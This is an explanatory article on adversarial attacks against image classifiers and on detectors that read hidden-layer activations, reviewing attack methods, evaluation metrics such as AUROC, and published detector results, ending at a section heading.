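# Detecting adversarial examples from hidden-layer activations and reconstructing clean images from them

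## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine and altered copies of it, then pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the printouts. The app labelled the original "washer" and mislabelled the altered copies.

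Much of the work on adversarial examples tries to build classifiers that resist them. Other work leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second component. Two such components use the values computed by the classifier's intermediate layers. A detector uses them to decide whether an input is adversarial. A reconstruction network uses them to rebuild the image, and the rebuilt image can either reveal the attack or replace the suspect input.

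### A classifier as a chain of layers

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one probability per class. Between the two lies a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write layer i as

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

The layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights Aⁱ, adds a vector of constants bⁱ, and applies ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs of an intermediate, or hidden, layer are its activations. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's label.

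Take an image of just two grey pixels, x = (0.55, 0.50), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a network with a single hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂) = 6
h₂ = ReLU(20x₂ − 10x₁) = 4.5

The activations are (6, 4.5). The logit for class A is h₁ − h₂ = 1.5, and the logit for class B is h₂ − h₁ = −1.5. Softmax gives A 95% and B 5%. Darkening the first pixel by 0.05 and brightening the second by 0.05 changes the activations to (4.5, 6). The logits swap, and the network gives B 95%. If a person would still call the image an A, the altered image is an adversarial example. Real networks differ mainly in scale. Even a small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 input values.

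### What counts as a small change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they also wrote φ(x) for the activations of a layer on input x. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise was much less effective. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

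Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which stays low when many pixels change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two-pixel attack above has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.071 and an L∞ size of 0.05. An attack usually caps one of these norms at a chosen value, the perturbation size ε (epsilon). Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the norms matches human perception exactly.

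Values of ε from different papers can't always be compared directly, because some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. In most of their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale. The value 0.25, common on MNIST, is about 64 grey levels, which is tolerable there only because the digits are close to pure black and white.

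An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number J that rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, but an attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how J changes with each pixel.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once and moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

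x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. In the two-pixel network, the loss for A rises when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so ε = 0.05 produces the altered image above. The method works on large images because small effects add up. If a unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift the unit's value by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed. Using ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

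Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each step and clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. They changed pixels by one grey level per step and used 20 steps for an attack with ε = 16. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, and started it from random points inside the allowed region. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is the argument for using PGD as a benchmark.

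*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, with no ε fixed in advance. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, so that flat boundaries separate the classes. It moves the image to the nearest boundary, linearises again, and repeats until the label changes, making the change 2% larger to cross the boundary. The two-pixel network is already linear near x, so one step reaches its boundary at (0.525, 0.525), an L2 distance of 0.035 and half that of the fast gradient example. On real networks, DeepFool's changes were typically about a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

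The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises distance, but lets the attacker set how firmly the classifier must commit to the wrong answer. For a target class t and logits Z, it searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The constant c balances closeness against success, and the attacker finds it by binary search. The confidence setting κ (kappa) is the margin by which the target's logit must beat all the others before the second term stops affecting the search. With κ = 0, the search settles at the boundary. In the two-pixel network, κ = 3 moves the result to (0.50, 0.55), twice as far from the original. A detector's result against this attack therefore means little unless κ is reported. At κ = 0, the attack needs only very small changes. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 distance was 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, when Carlini and Wagner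 took the easiest wrong class for each image.

In the same comparison, the fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images. A detection rate therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator counts altered images that failed to fool the classifier.

### What the attacker knows

In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know about the defence. The zero-knowledge attacker targets only the classifier and does not know there is a detector, which makes the attack unaware. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and the training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an input that gets past both. An attack is adaptive if it is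 designed to beat the classifier and the defence together, however much the attacker knows.

An attacker with limited knowledge usually trains a substitute detector on similar data, attacks it, and hopes the resulting examples also fool the real detector. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, though unevenly. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples made for one MNIST model on five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

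The unaware attack is the easiest test for a defence, and a detector that fails it will fail the others. Passing it shows only that the detector works against attackers who are not trying to evade it. The label "white-box" can mean that the attacker has access to the classifier's weights alone or to the detector's too, so the label does not identify which test a paper ran.

### Detectors and reconstruction networks

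An activation-based detector takes φ(x) from one or more layers and returns a score that should be high for adversarial inputs. This can work if adversarial inputs produce unusual activations even when their pixels are very close to those of a clean image. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trains one autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it, for each chosen hidden layer. A separate classifier then uses features from the autoencoders to decide whether the input is adversarial.

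A reconstruction network g maps the activations back to pixels, so that g(φ(x)) should resemble x. The distance between x and g(φ(x)) is the reconstruction error, which can be used to detect adversarial inputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) explains the reasoning for ordinary autoencoders, which start from pixels. A network that has learned to rebuild clean data should also rebuild new clean data well, so a large error suggests that the input is far from clean data. The rebuilt image can also be given to the classifier in place of the original, which is called purification. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists such defences under "input reconstruction", more rarely called "input refactoring". Its examples also start from pixels and include autoencoders that learn to map adversarial images to the clean originals.

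These two uses require different behavior from g. To expose an attack through its reconstruction error, g should reconstruct adversarial inputs badly, but to undo an attack, it should recover the clean image from activations the attacker has disturbed. Which behavior g learns depends heavily on whether it is trained on clean images alone (clean-only training) or on adversarial images with their clean originals as targets (paired training).

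### Judging a detector

A detector flags an input as adversarial when the input's score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three adversarial inputs score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Many papers shorten the name to AUC.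 In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), the AUC of a single detector on CIFAR-10 ranges from 77% to 51% across attack settings.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a given false positive rate. For example, a detector that scores every adversarial input above 90% of clean inputs and below the other 10% has an AUROC of 90%. So does a detector that scores 80% of adversarial inputs above all clean inputs and cannot distinguish the rest from clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the second detector catches 81% of attacks, while the first catches none because its threshold is above the scores of all adversarial inputs.

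For this reason, many evaluations fix the false positive rate and report the detection rate at that rate. Choosing the threshold requires only clean data. For a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is the score that 5% of clean inputs exceed. A detection rate is of little use without its false positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors designed for simpler images on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean inputs.

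When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its detection rate is high and its false positive rate is low. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. A million inputs contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector flags 900. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which is 49,950 false alarms, so under 2% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09%.

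This result depends on the share of attacks in the traffic, which neither AUROC nor the false positive rate reflects. Two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be real if 1 input in 10 were an attack, and 95% would be real on a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 70% of attacks and flagged 40% of clean images, as in the CIFAR-10 test, would raise 700 real alarms and nearly 400,000 false ones per million inputs.

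## What a small perturbation does to the hidden layers

Changing every pixel of a photograph by up to 8 grey levels out of 255 barely alters how it looks, but can change a hidden unit's activation more than replacing the photograph with a different one would. Goodfellow and colleagues trace this to the weighted sum that each unit computes.

### Small changes that add up

Before ReLU, and ignoring the bias, a unit with weights w has the value w · x. A perturbation aligned with the weights raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε. This shifts the unit's value by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. The fast gradient sign method is based on this shift.

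Take a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, and a unit whose weights are all +0.1 or −0.1 with random signs. Suppose the pixel values are independent and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The contributions of an ordinary image then mostly cancel, while those of an aligned perturbation all add up:

ordinary variation: 0.1 × 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 1.4
aligned perturbation, ε = 8/255: 0.1 × (8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 9.6
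same perturbation with random signs: 0.1 × (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.17

The aligned perturbation shifts the unit by about seven times its ordinary variation. Random noise of the same size per pixel typically shifts it only 1/55 as much, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Training on random noise therefore does little to protect a network. On MNIST, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on fast gradient examples instead cut the error rate to 17.9%.

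The example depends on the ordinary contributions cancelling. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that w · x can also grow in proportion to n when a unit's weights match a pattern in the images, and extra pixels then give the attacker no advantage. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. At both sizes, it took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel to make the classifier get 99% of digits wrong, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are nearly identical, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

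They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly, so the shortest way to change its answer was to turn the black half grey and then white, which a person would also see as a change of class. High dimension and linear units are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the attacker also needs directions in which a very small change to the picture strongly affects the classifier.

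### From the first layer to the last

An attack on a deep network has to change units several layers away from the pixels, so one perturbation must act through many first-layer units at once. Suppose 100 units like the one above feed a second-layer unit through weights of +1 or −1, again with random signs, and with ReLU left out to keep the sums simple. The perturbation that moves the second-layer unit most can't also be the best one for each of the 100 first-layer units, and it shifts each of them by only about 0.77 on average, roughly half its ordinary variation. But all 100 shifts push the second-layer unit the same way, and together they move it by about 77, compared with its ordinary variation of about 14.

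The perturbation is about one eighth the size of ordinary variation in the pixels, half its size in the first layer, and 5.5 times its size in the second-layer unit. It grows because later units add up small shifts that the attacker has coordinated, and no single weight in this network is large.

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe the same gradual growth in real networks and show what it looks like halfway through one. They used PGD with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale to make ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, label a digital clock as a space heater. They then compared feature maps, which each show one filter's output at every position in the image. Strong activations were mostly on the informative parts of the clean photograph, but on the adversarial copy they also covered irrelevant regions.

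Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this noise, though easy to see, is hard to measure because a change of architecture or training also changes the scale of the activations. Their pictures are better evidence that the noise exists than of how fast it grows. Filters that smooth the feature maps removed some of the noise and modestly raised the accuracy of an already adversarially trained network under attack, from 52.5% to 55.7%. *First line of defense* (2024) also shows noisier ResNet-50 feature maps under attack, and much cleaner ones after a change to the network's first layer, though its authors chose the maps that best illustrated the effect.

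Feature maps do not show what the extra activations represent. Researchers examined this more directly in a small, preliminary experiment with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They built a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable on top of CLIP's image encoder. At each layer they trained linear probes, linear classifiers that use the activations to predict whether the image has some property, such as being yellow or containing a sphere. They then attacked images with repeated fast gradient steps and recorded the probes' predictions after each step.

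As an attack shifted the classifier's prediction for a picture of a lemon to "tomato", the layer 11 probe reading for "ovaloid" fell and the reading for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" reading did not change at layers 0 and 6. When the target was "banana", the "yellow" reading stayed the same at layers 6 and 11, which would be expected if the attack changes only the features that distinguish the two classes. The late activations had moved towards the target class rather than just becoming noisier.

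The steady readings in the early layers are harder to interpret because the shape probes worked less well there and may have missed a change. Colour probes worked about equally well in all layers, so testing for a colour that differs between the two fruits would be fairer. The experimenters nevertheless proposed detecting attacks by checking whether early and late probes disagree. In one case, the probability of a concept rose from 0.2 at layer 0 to 0.35 at layer 4 and 0.8 at layer 8, then dropped to 0 at layer 10.

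Other evidence suggests that the vulnerability starts much earlier in the network. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that clean and adversarial inputs produce substantially different activation distributions at every level of a network. Retraining only the early layers on adversarial examples made the network much less vulnerable, while retraining only the late layers did not make it robust.

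This is compatible with a late move towards the wrong class. In the two-layer example, each first-layer unit stays well within its ordinary range, but the information that produces the large shift in the second layer is already spread across 100 first-layer units. A detector attached to the first layer could compute the same sum as the second-layer unit, and so detect an attack even when each early activation is close to its clean value. Published results differ on the best depth for detection. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* finds the deepest layers most useful, whereas *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* gets better results from low-level features.

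### When the attacker changes the activations directly

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, study networks split between two machines. A small device such as a camera runs the first layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker intercepts the activations and replaces them, leaving the image unchanged. Yousefi and Debroy found detection harder at deeper layers in two of the three networks they tested.

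To make the replacement, the attacker first trains a variational autoencoder on intercepted activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into activations. The attacker mixes the code z₀ of the real activations with a target code zₜ,

z = (1 − ν)z₀ + νzₜ

and sends the server the decoded result. The strength ν runs from 0, which mixes in nothing, to 1, which replaces the code completely. The server's detector uses a second autoencoder, trained only on clean activations, and looks for inputs that it reconstructs badly or encodes unusually. Yousefi and Debroy also added bursts of noise to the transmitted activations to imitate a poor connection.

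With ν = 0.8 and severe noise, the detector's AUROC on VGG19 was at least 99% when the split came after layer 12, 16 or 18, but 56% when it came after layer 20. On AlexNet, the AUROC fell from 95% at layer 3 to 57% at layer 10, although it was higher at layer 8 (92%) than at layer 6 (77%). On MobileNet, it rose from 82% at layer 20 to 98% at layer 40, then fell to 93% at layer 50. The VGG19 result for layer 20 also varied with ν. At the same noise level, the AUROC was 85% for ν = 0.6 and 66% for ν = 1, so the sharp drop at ν = 0.8 may be partly due to that setting.

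Yousefi and Debroy attribute the trend to stealth, arguing that deeper activations carry more of the image's meaning, so the attacker's autoencoder can produce replacements that look natural and lead to confident wrong answers. Their figures also suggest that the autoencoder copies early activations badly enough that the damage would be easy to detect, whatever the attacker's goal. At ν = 0, where the attacker only encodes and decodes the activations without mixing anything in, the server still misclassified 77% of inputs at layer 12 of VGG19 and 83% at layer 3 of AlexNet.

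These results are consistent with a pixel perturbation growing as it passes through a network. An attacker who intercepts activations can set them directly to values close to those of clean inputs, whereas an attacker who changes pixels can only produce deep activations that result from passing some permitted image through all the earlier layers. Depth in this study means the layer where the attacker intervenes, so no earlier layer has amplified the change. The results therefore do not show which layer a detector should read when the attack is in the image.

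### Why adversarial inputs might share a direction

A detector has to recognise new attacks, so large changes in the activations are useful only if they have something in common across attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) describe it as an open question whether adversarial examples are regular enough to detect. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial inputs are like the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. If adversarial inputs are scattered through the space of images in this way, they need not lie in any common direction from the clean data.

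Tanay and Griffin offer an alternative explanation, boundary tilting. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values. A classifier is trained to separate the classes on this sheet, but the boundary between them extends beyond it, where there is no data to fix the boundary's angle. If the boundary is tilted nearly parallel to the sheet, it can still separate the training images well while passing very close to all of them. A small perturbation that moves an image off the sheet can then push it across the boundary.

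Their formulas can be applied to an example with two directions. The data has a standard deviation of 1 along direction y, which separates the classes, and 0.001 along direction z. Tilting the boundary so that its perpendicular moves from 9° to 81° away from y changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the distance from an image at y = 1 to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16.

The shortest path to the second boundary runs almost entirely along z. It moves the image by about 0.15, which is small compared with the spread of the data along y but more than 150 standard deviations along z. Images on the other side of the boundary move the opposite way along z. A detector that measured distance along z would catch attacks on either class, even though each perturbation was small overall. The same should hold for activations if the hidden layers preserve or amplify that direction.

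Tanay and Griffin regard strong tilting as a form of overfitting. In their experiments with linear support vector machines, weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on complicated solutions) produced stronger adversarial examples. This direct evidence comes from linear classifiers, and they say that picturing a deep network as a flat boundary near a thin sheet is a severe oversimplification. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. If so, adversarial examples for such a network should lie closer to natural images, which would make them harder to detect.

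### A regularity of the data or of the attack

The regularity that a detector uses could instead come from the procedure that generated the attacks. PGD and similar attacks follow gradients of the same kind of loss, and may change the hidden layers in similar ways for that reason alone. The detector would then be detecting the procedure, and could miss an attack that worked differently.

Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, provides a comparison across attacks. His score starts from a singular value decomposition of a layer's weights, which yields perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the layer responds to them. He projects the activations onto these directions and adds up the squared values along the last 100, where the response is weakest. He tested the score on the four attacks of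 AutoAttack, a standard suite. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB-T searches for a minimal change, and Square tries random patches without using gradients. For a 70-layer network trained normally on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the AUROC in per cent was:

| Layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
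| 17 | 87.1 | 98.4 | 56.3 | 62.9 |
| 18 | 91.1 | 99.0 | 56.4 | 52.8 |
| 70 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 34.0 | 34.6 |

At layer 18, the same score separates APGD-T from clean inputs almost perfectly but barely separates FAB-T or Square from them. At the final layer, FAB-T and Square inputs score higher than clean inputs well under 50% of the time, while APGD-CE inputs always do. This reversal would be unexpected if all attacks shifted activations in the same direction.

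The results for the middle layers are less conclusive. FAB-T searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, so it might move activations in the same direction as APGD-T but less far, which would also give an AUROC only slightly above 50%. Comparing the activation changes at equal perturbation sizes would help to show whether the two attacks move activations in different directions or only by different amounts.

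Rezaei's results for an adversarially trained network fit the tilting account better. In that network, the scores of clean and adversarial inputs overlapped heavily at every layer he examined, as we would expect if adversarial training had removed the tilt. This support is indirect, because the directions that a layer's weights respond to weakly are not necessarily those in which natural images vary little.

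Both explanations could be partly right, since a network may have many weak directions and each attack may exploit some of them. Metzen and colleagues point to earlier work on universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to most images. The existence of such patterns suggests some regularity, but a network has many of them and they can have little in common. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) concludes that when a detector is trained on generated attacks, its training set covers only an unknown fraction of the possible attacks.

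## Training a binary detector on hidden-layer outputs

Training a network to recognise adversarial inputs is a direct way to test whether they have something in common. Metzen and colleagues attached a small neural network to one hidden layer of an image classifier and trained it to distinguish the activations of clean images from those of attacked ones. This detector recognised most attacks of the kind it was trained on, but its accuracy fell almost to chance against an attacker who could see it.

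### Building the detector

The procedure starts with an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on 45,000 clean images, and it classified 91.3% of the clean test images correctly. They then froze its weights, so adding a detector could not change its predictions.

Next they chose one attack and applied it to every training image. This gave them 45,000 adversarial images to set beside the 45,000 originals. The originals received the label t = 0 and the attacked copies the label t = 1. Each image then passes through the frozen classifier as far as the chosen layer, where the detector branches off. The detector is a convolutional network, so it can use the positions of activations as well as their values. It outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial, and training minimises the cross-entropy

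J_det = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

For an attacked image, the detector's loss is 0.11 if it assigns a probability of p = 0.9 to an attack, and 2.3 if p = 0.1. Training adjusts only the detector's weights. On CIFAR-10, training took 20 passes through the data.

They repeated this for five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, BIM, a version of BIM that limits the L2 norm instead of L∞, and DeepFool under each of the two norms. The perturbations were too small for people to see in any of these settings. For the L∞ attacks, ε ran from 1 to 4 grey levels out of 255. The largest L2 perturbation had a length of 80 on the same scale, or about 1.4 grey levels per pixel value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

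They define detectability as the detector's accuracy on a test set containing every clean test image and its attacked copy, so guessing scores 50%. The attacked half includes images that the classifier still labeled correctly. Accuracy does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, so these results do not translate directly into a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

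On CIFAR-10, detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Larger perturbations fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect. Examples from DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, were harder to detect than those from the fast gradient sign method.

Even within one network, the best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. For the fast gradient sign method and both versions of BIM, it was a middle layer, where the network has already extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution of the image. DeepFool was easiest to detect from a later layer. This variation may partly explain why published results disagree about the best depth.

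The experiment on larger images used ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a pretrained VGG16 classifier. The detector applied five convolutional layers of its own to the output of the classifier's fourth pooling layer. Detectability was at least 85% for every setting except the L2 version of BIM with ε = 400. At that setting, the smallest L2 perturbation tested on these images, the detector did no better than chance.

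### Transfer between perturbation sizes and attacks

A detector trained on small perturbations usually recognised larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large perturbations did much worse on small ones.

To see how this could happen, suppose the detector reduces the activations to a single score, clean images score around 0, and an attack raises the score by about ε. A detector trained on attacks with ε = 4 will have a threshold near 2, halfway between the two groups, so an attack with ε = 1 will be classified as clean. A detector trained on attacks with ε = 1 will have a threshold near 0.5, so it will also catch attacks with ε = 4. If this is the whole explanation, choosing a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy. AUROC would help test this because it covers every threshold, but Metzen and colleagues measured only accuracy.

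The ImageNet failure was an exception to this pattern. Metzen and colleagues tested the detector trained on the L2 attack with ε = 1,200 at ε = 400, and it reached 78%, although a detector trained directly at ε = 400 had done no better than chance. The activations therefore contained a usable trace of the weaker attack. Metzen and colleagues suspect that direct training got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, where small changes to the detector's weights bring no improvement. Stronger perturbations presumably made the trace easier to find, and much of what the detector learned from them still applied to weaker ones. Failure to train a detector above chance is therefore only weak evidence that a layer contains no trace of an attack.

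Transfer between different attacks was just as uneven. On the ten ImageNet classes, the detectors' accuracies in per cent were:

| Trained on | Fast gradient | BIM, L∞ | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| BIM, L∞ | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| BIM, L2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

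The columns give the attack used for testing. The test set has only 500 clean images and their 500 attacked copies, so differences of one or two points mean little, but many of the gaps are far larger. The detector trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool scored at least 81% on every test attack, while the one trained on the fast gradient sign method scored only 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

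The CIFAR-10 results fit this only partly. A detector trained on BIM again recognised the weaker fast gradient examples, and the reverse did not hold. But detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks, whereas those trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool. The DeepFool detectors also took their input from a later layer than the others, so the difference could come from the layer as much as from the attack.

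### An attacker who can see the detector

All of these attacks were unaware. For an adaptive attack, Metzen and colleagues let the attacker compute the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's, by working backwards from p through the detector and the classifier's early layers to the pixels. They changed each step of BIM to

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α[ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ] )

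J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label. J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", which rises as the detector assigns a higher probability to the image being clean. Clip enforces the limit ε, as in BIM, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector.

Where the two gradients have the same sign, a pixel moves by the full step α. Where they differ, it moves by α(1 − 2σ) in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. With their step of 0.25 grey levels and σ = 0.3, the smaller step is 0.1 grey levels. As long as σ is below 0.5, the attack never moves a pixel against the classifier's gradient, but it takes smaller steps where following that gradient would make the image easier to detect.

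With ε = 1 and σ = 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, even though this test counted only attacked images that had fooled the classifier.

In reply, they trained a new detector against the adaptive attack. They generated new adversarial images for every batch instead of preparing them in advance, so the attack changed as the detector did. They attacked each image with probability one half and drew σ at random between 0 and 1. Training converged without careful tuning, although it could have oscillated, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. The retrained detector stayed above 70% for every value of σ.

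That is a large improvement, but the test used the same attack as the training, at a perturbation of one grey level. An accuracy of 70% is still far from usable. If the errors were spread evenly between clean and adversarial images, the detector would wrongly flag three in ten clean images. Carlini and Wagner later attacked detectors of this type and ranked those built from a second neural network as the least effective, in a passage that *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* (2019) quotes.

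### Statistics of filter outputs

A neural detector gives the attacker a smooth gradient to follow. Other designs use coarser inputs than raw activations, partly to try to deny the attacker that gradient.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li first looked for easily described differences between clean and adversarial images. They applied principal component analysis to the outputs of the 14th layer of a VGG network. This method finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the data varies along them. Clean and adversarial images overlapped completely along the first two directions. Along the last thousand or so, where clean images vary least, some adversarial images lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the mean.

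A classifier that used these last directions separated the two groups with 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it. The directions contribute almost nothing to the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there without weakening the attack.

Li and Li instead used statistics of convolutional layers. A layer with K filters produces K values at every position in the image, so one image supplies a sample of values for each filter. For each filter, they recorded the minimum, the maximum, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also projected the values onto the principal components and took the average size of each projection. These statistics summarize all positions, so the detector has no information about where in the image anything occurred.

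The detector is a chain of support vector machines, one per convolutional layer. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. The first machine uses statistics from the first layer. Images it classifies as clean leave the chain, and the rest go on to the second machine, which also uses statistics from the second layer. On VGG, the first machine alone cleared more than 80% of clean images without clearing any adversarial images.

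The detector catches an attack only if every stage flags it, so the detection rates of the stages multiply. On AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, Li and Li set thresholds for a true positive rate of 97%. Five stages at that rate would catch 0.97⁵, or 86%, of attacks. The advantage of the design is that false positive rates multiply too. If each of five stages wrongly flagged half of the clean images it received, the detector would flag only 3% of all clean images.

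They trained the chain on 2,000 adversarial images from the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues and tested it on 2,000 others and 5,000 clean images. Its accuracy was 83.4% on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16. Calling every image in that test set clean would have been 71% accurate, so the AUROC of 90.7% on AlexNet is more informative. The best single layer did noticeably worse than the chain, with 79% on AlexNet (the deepest layer) and 84% on VGG-16 (the third layer).

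The same AlexNet detector also recognised images produced by an evolutionary algorithm, with an AUROC of 98.2%, although it had never trained on any. These images are abstract patterns that people can't recognise but a network classifies confidently. Li and Li point out that their statistics differ from those of photographs from the first layer onwards. This makes them a much easier test of transfer than a new attack with invisible changes.

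An attacker can follow the gradient of a maximum or a percentile over positions, because each is the value at one particular position. Ordinary training does the same in networks with max-pooling layers. This weakens Li and Li's argument that their features essentially prevent gradient attacks because the features are not differentiable. Li and Li did not test an attack designed to evade their detector.

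### Discretised activation codes

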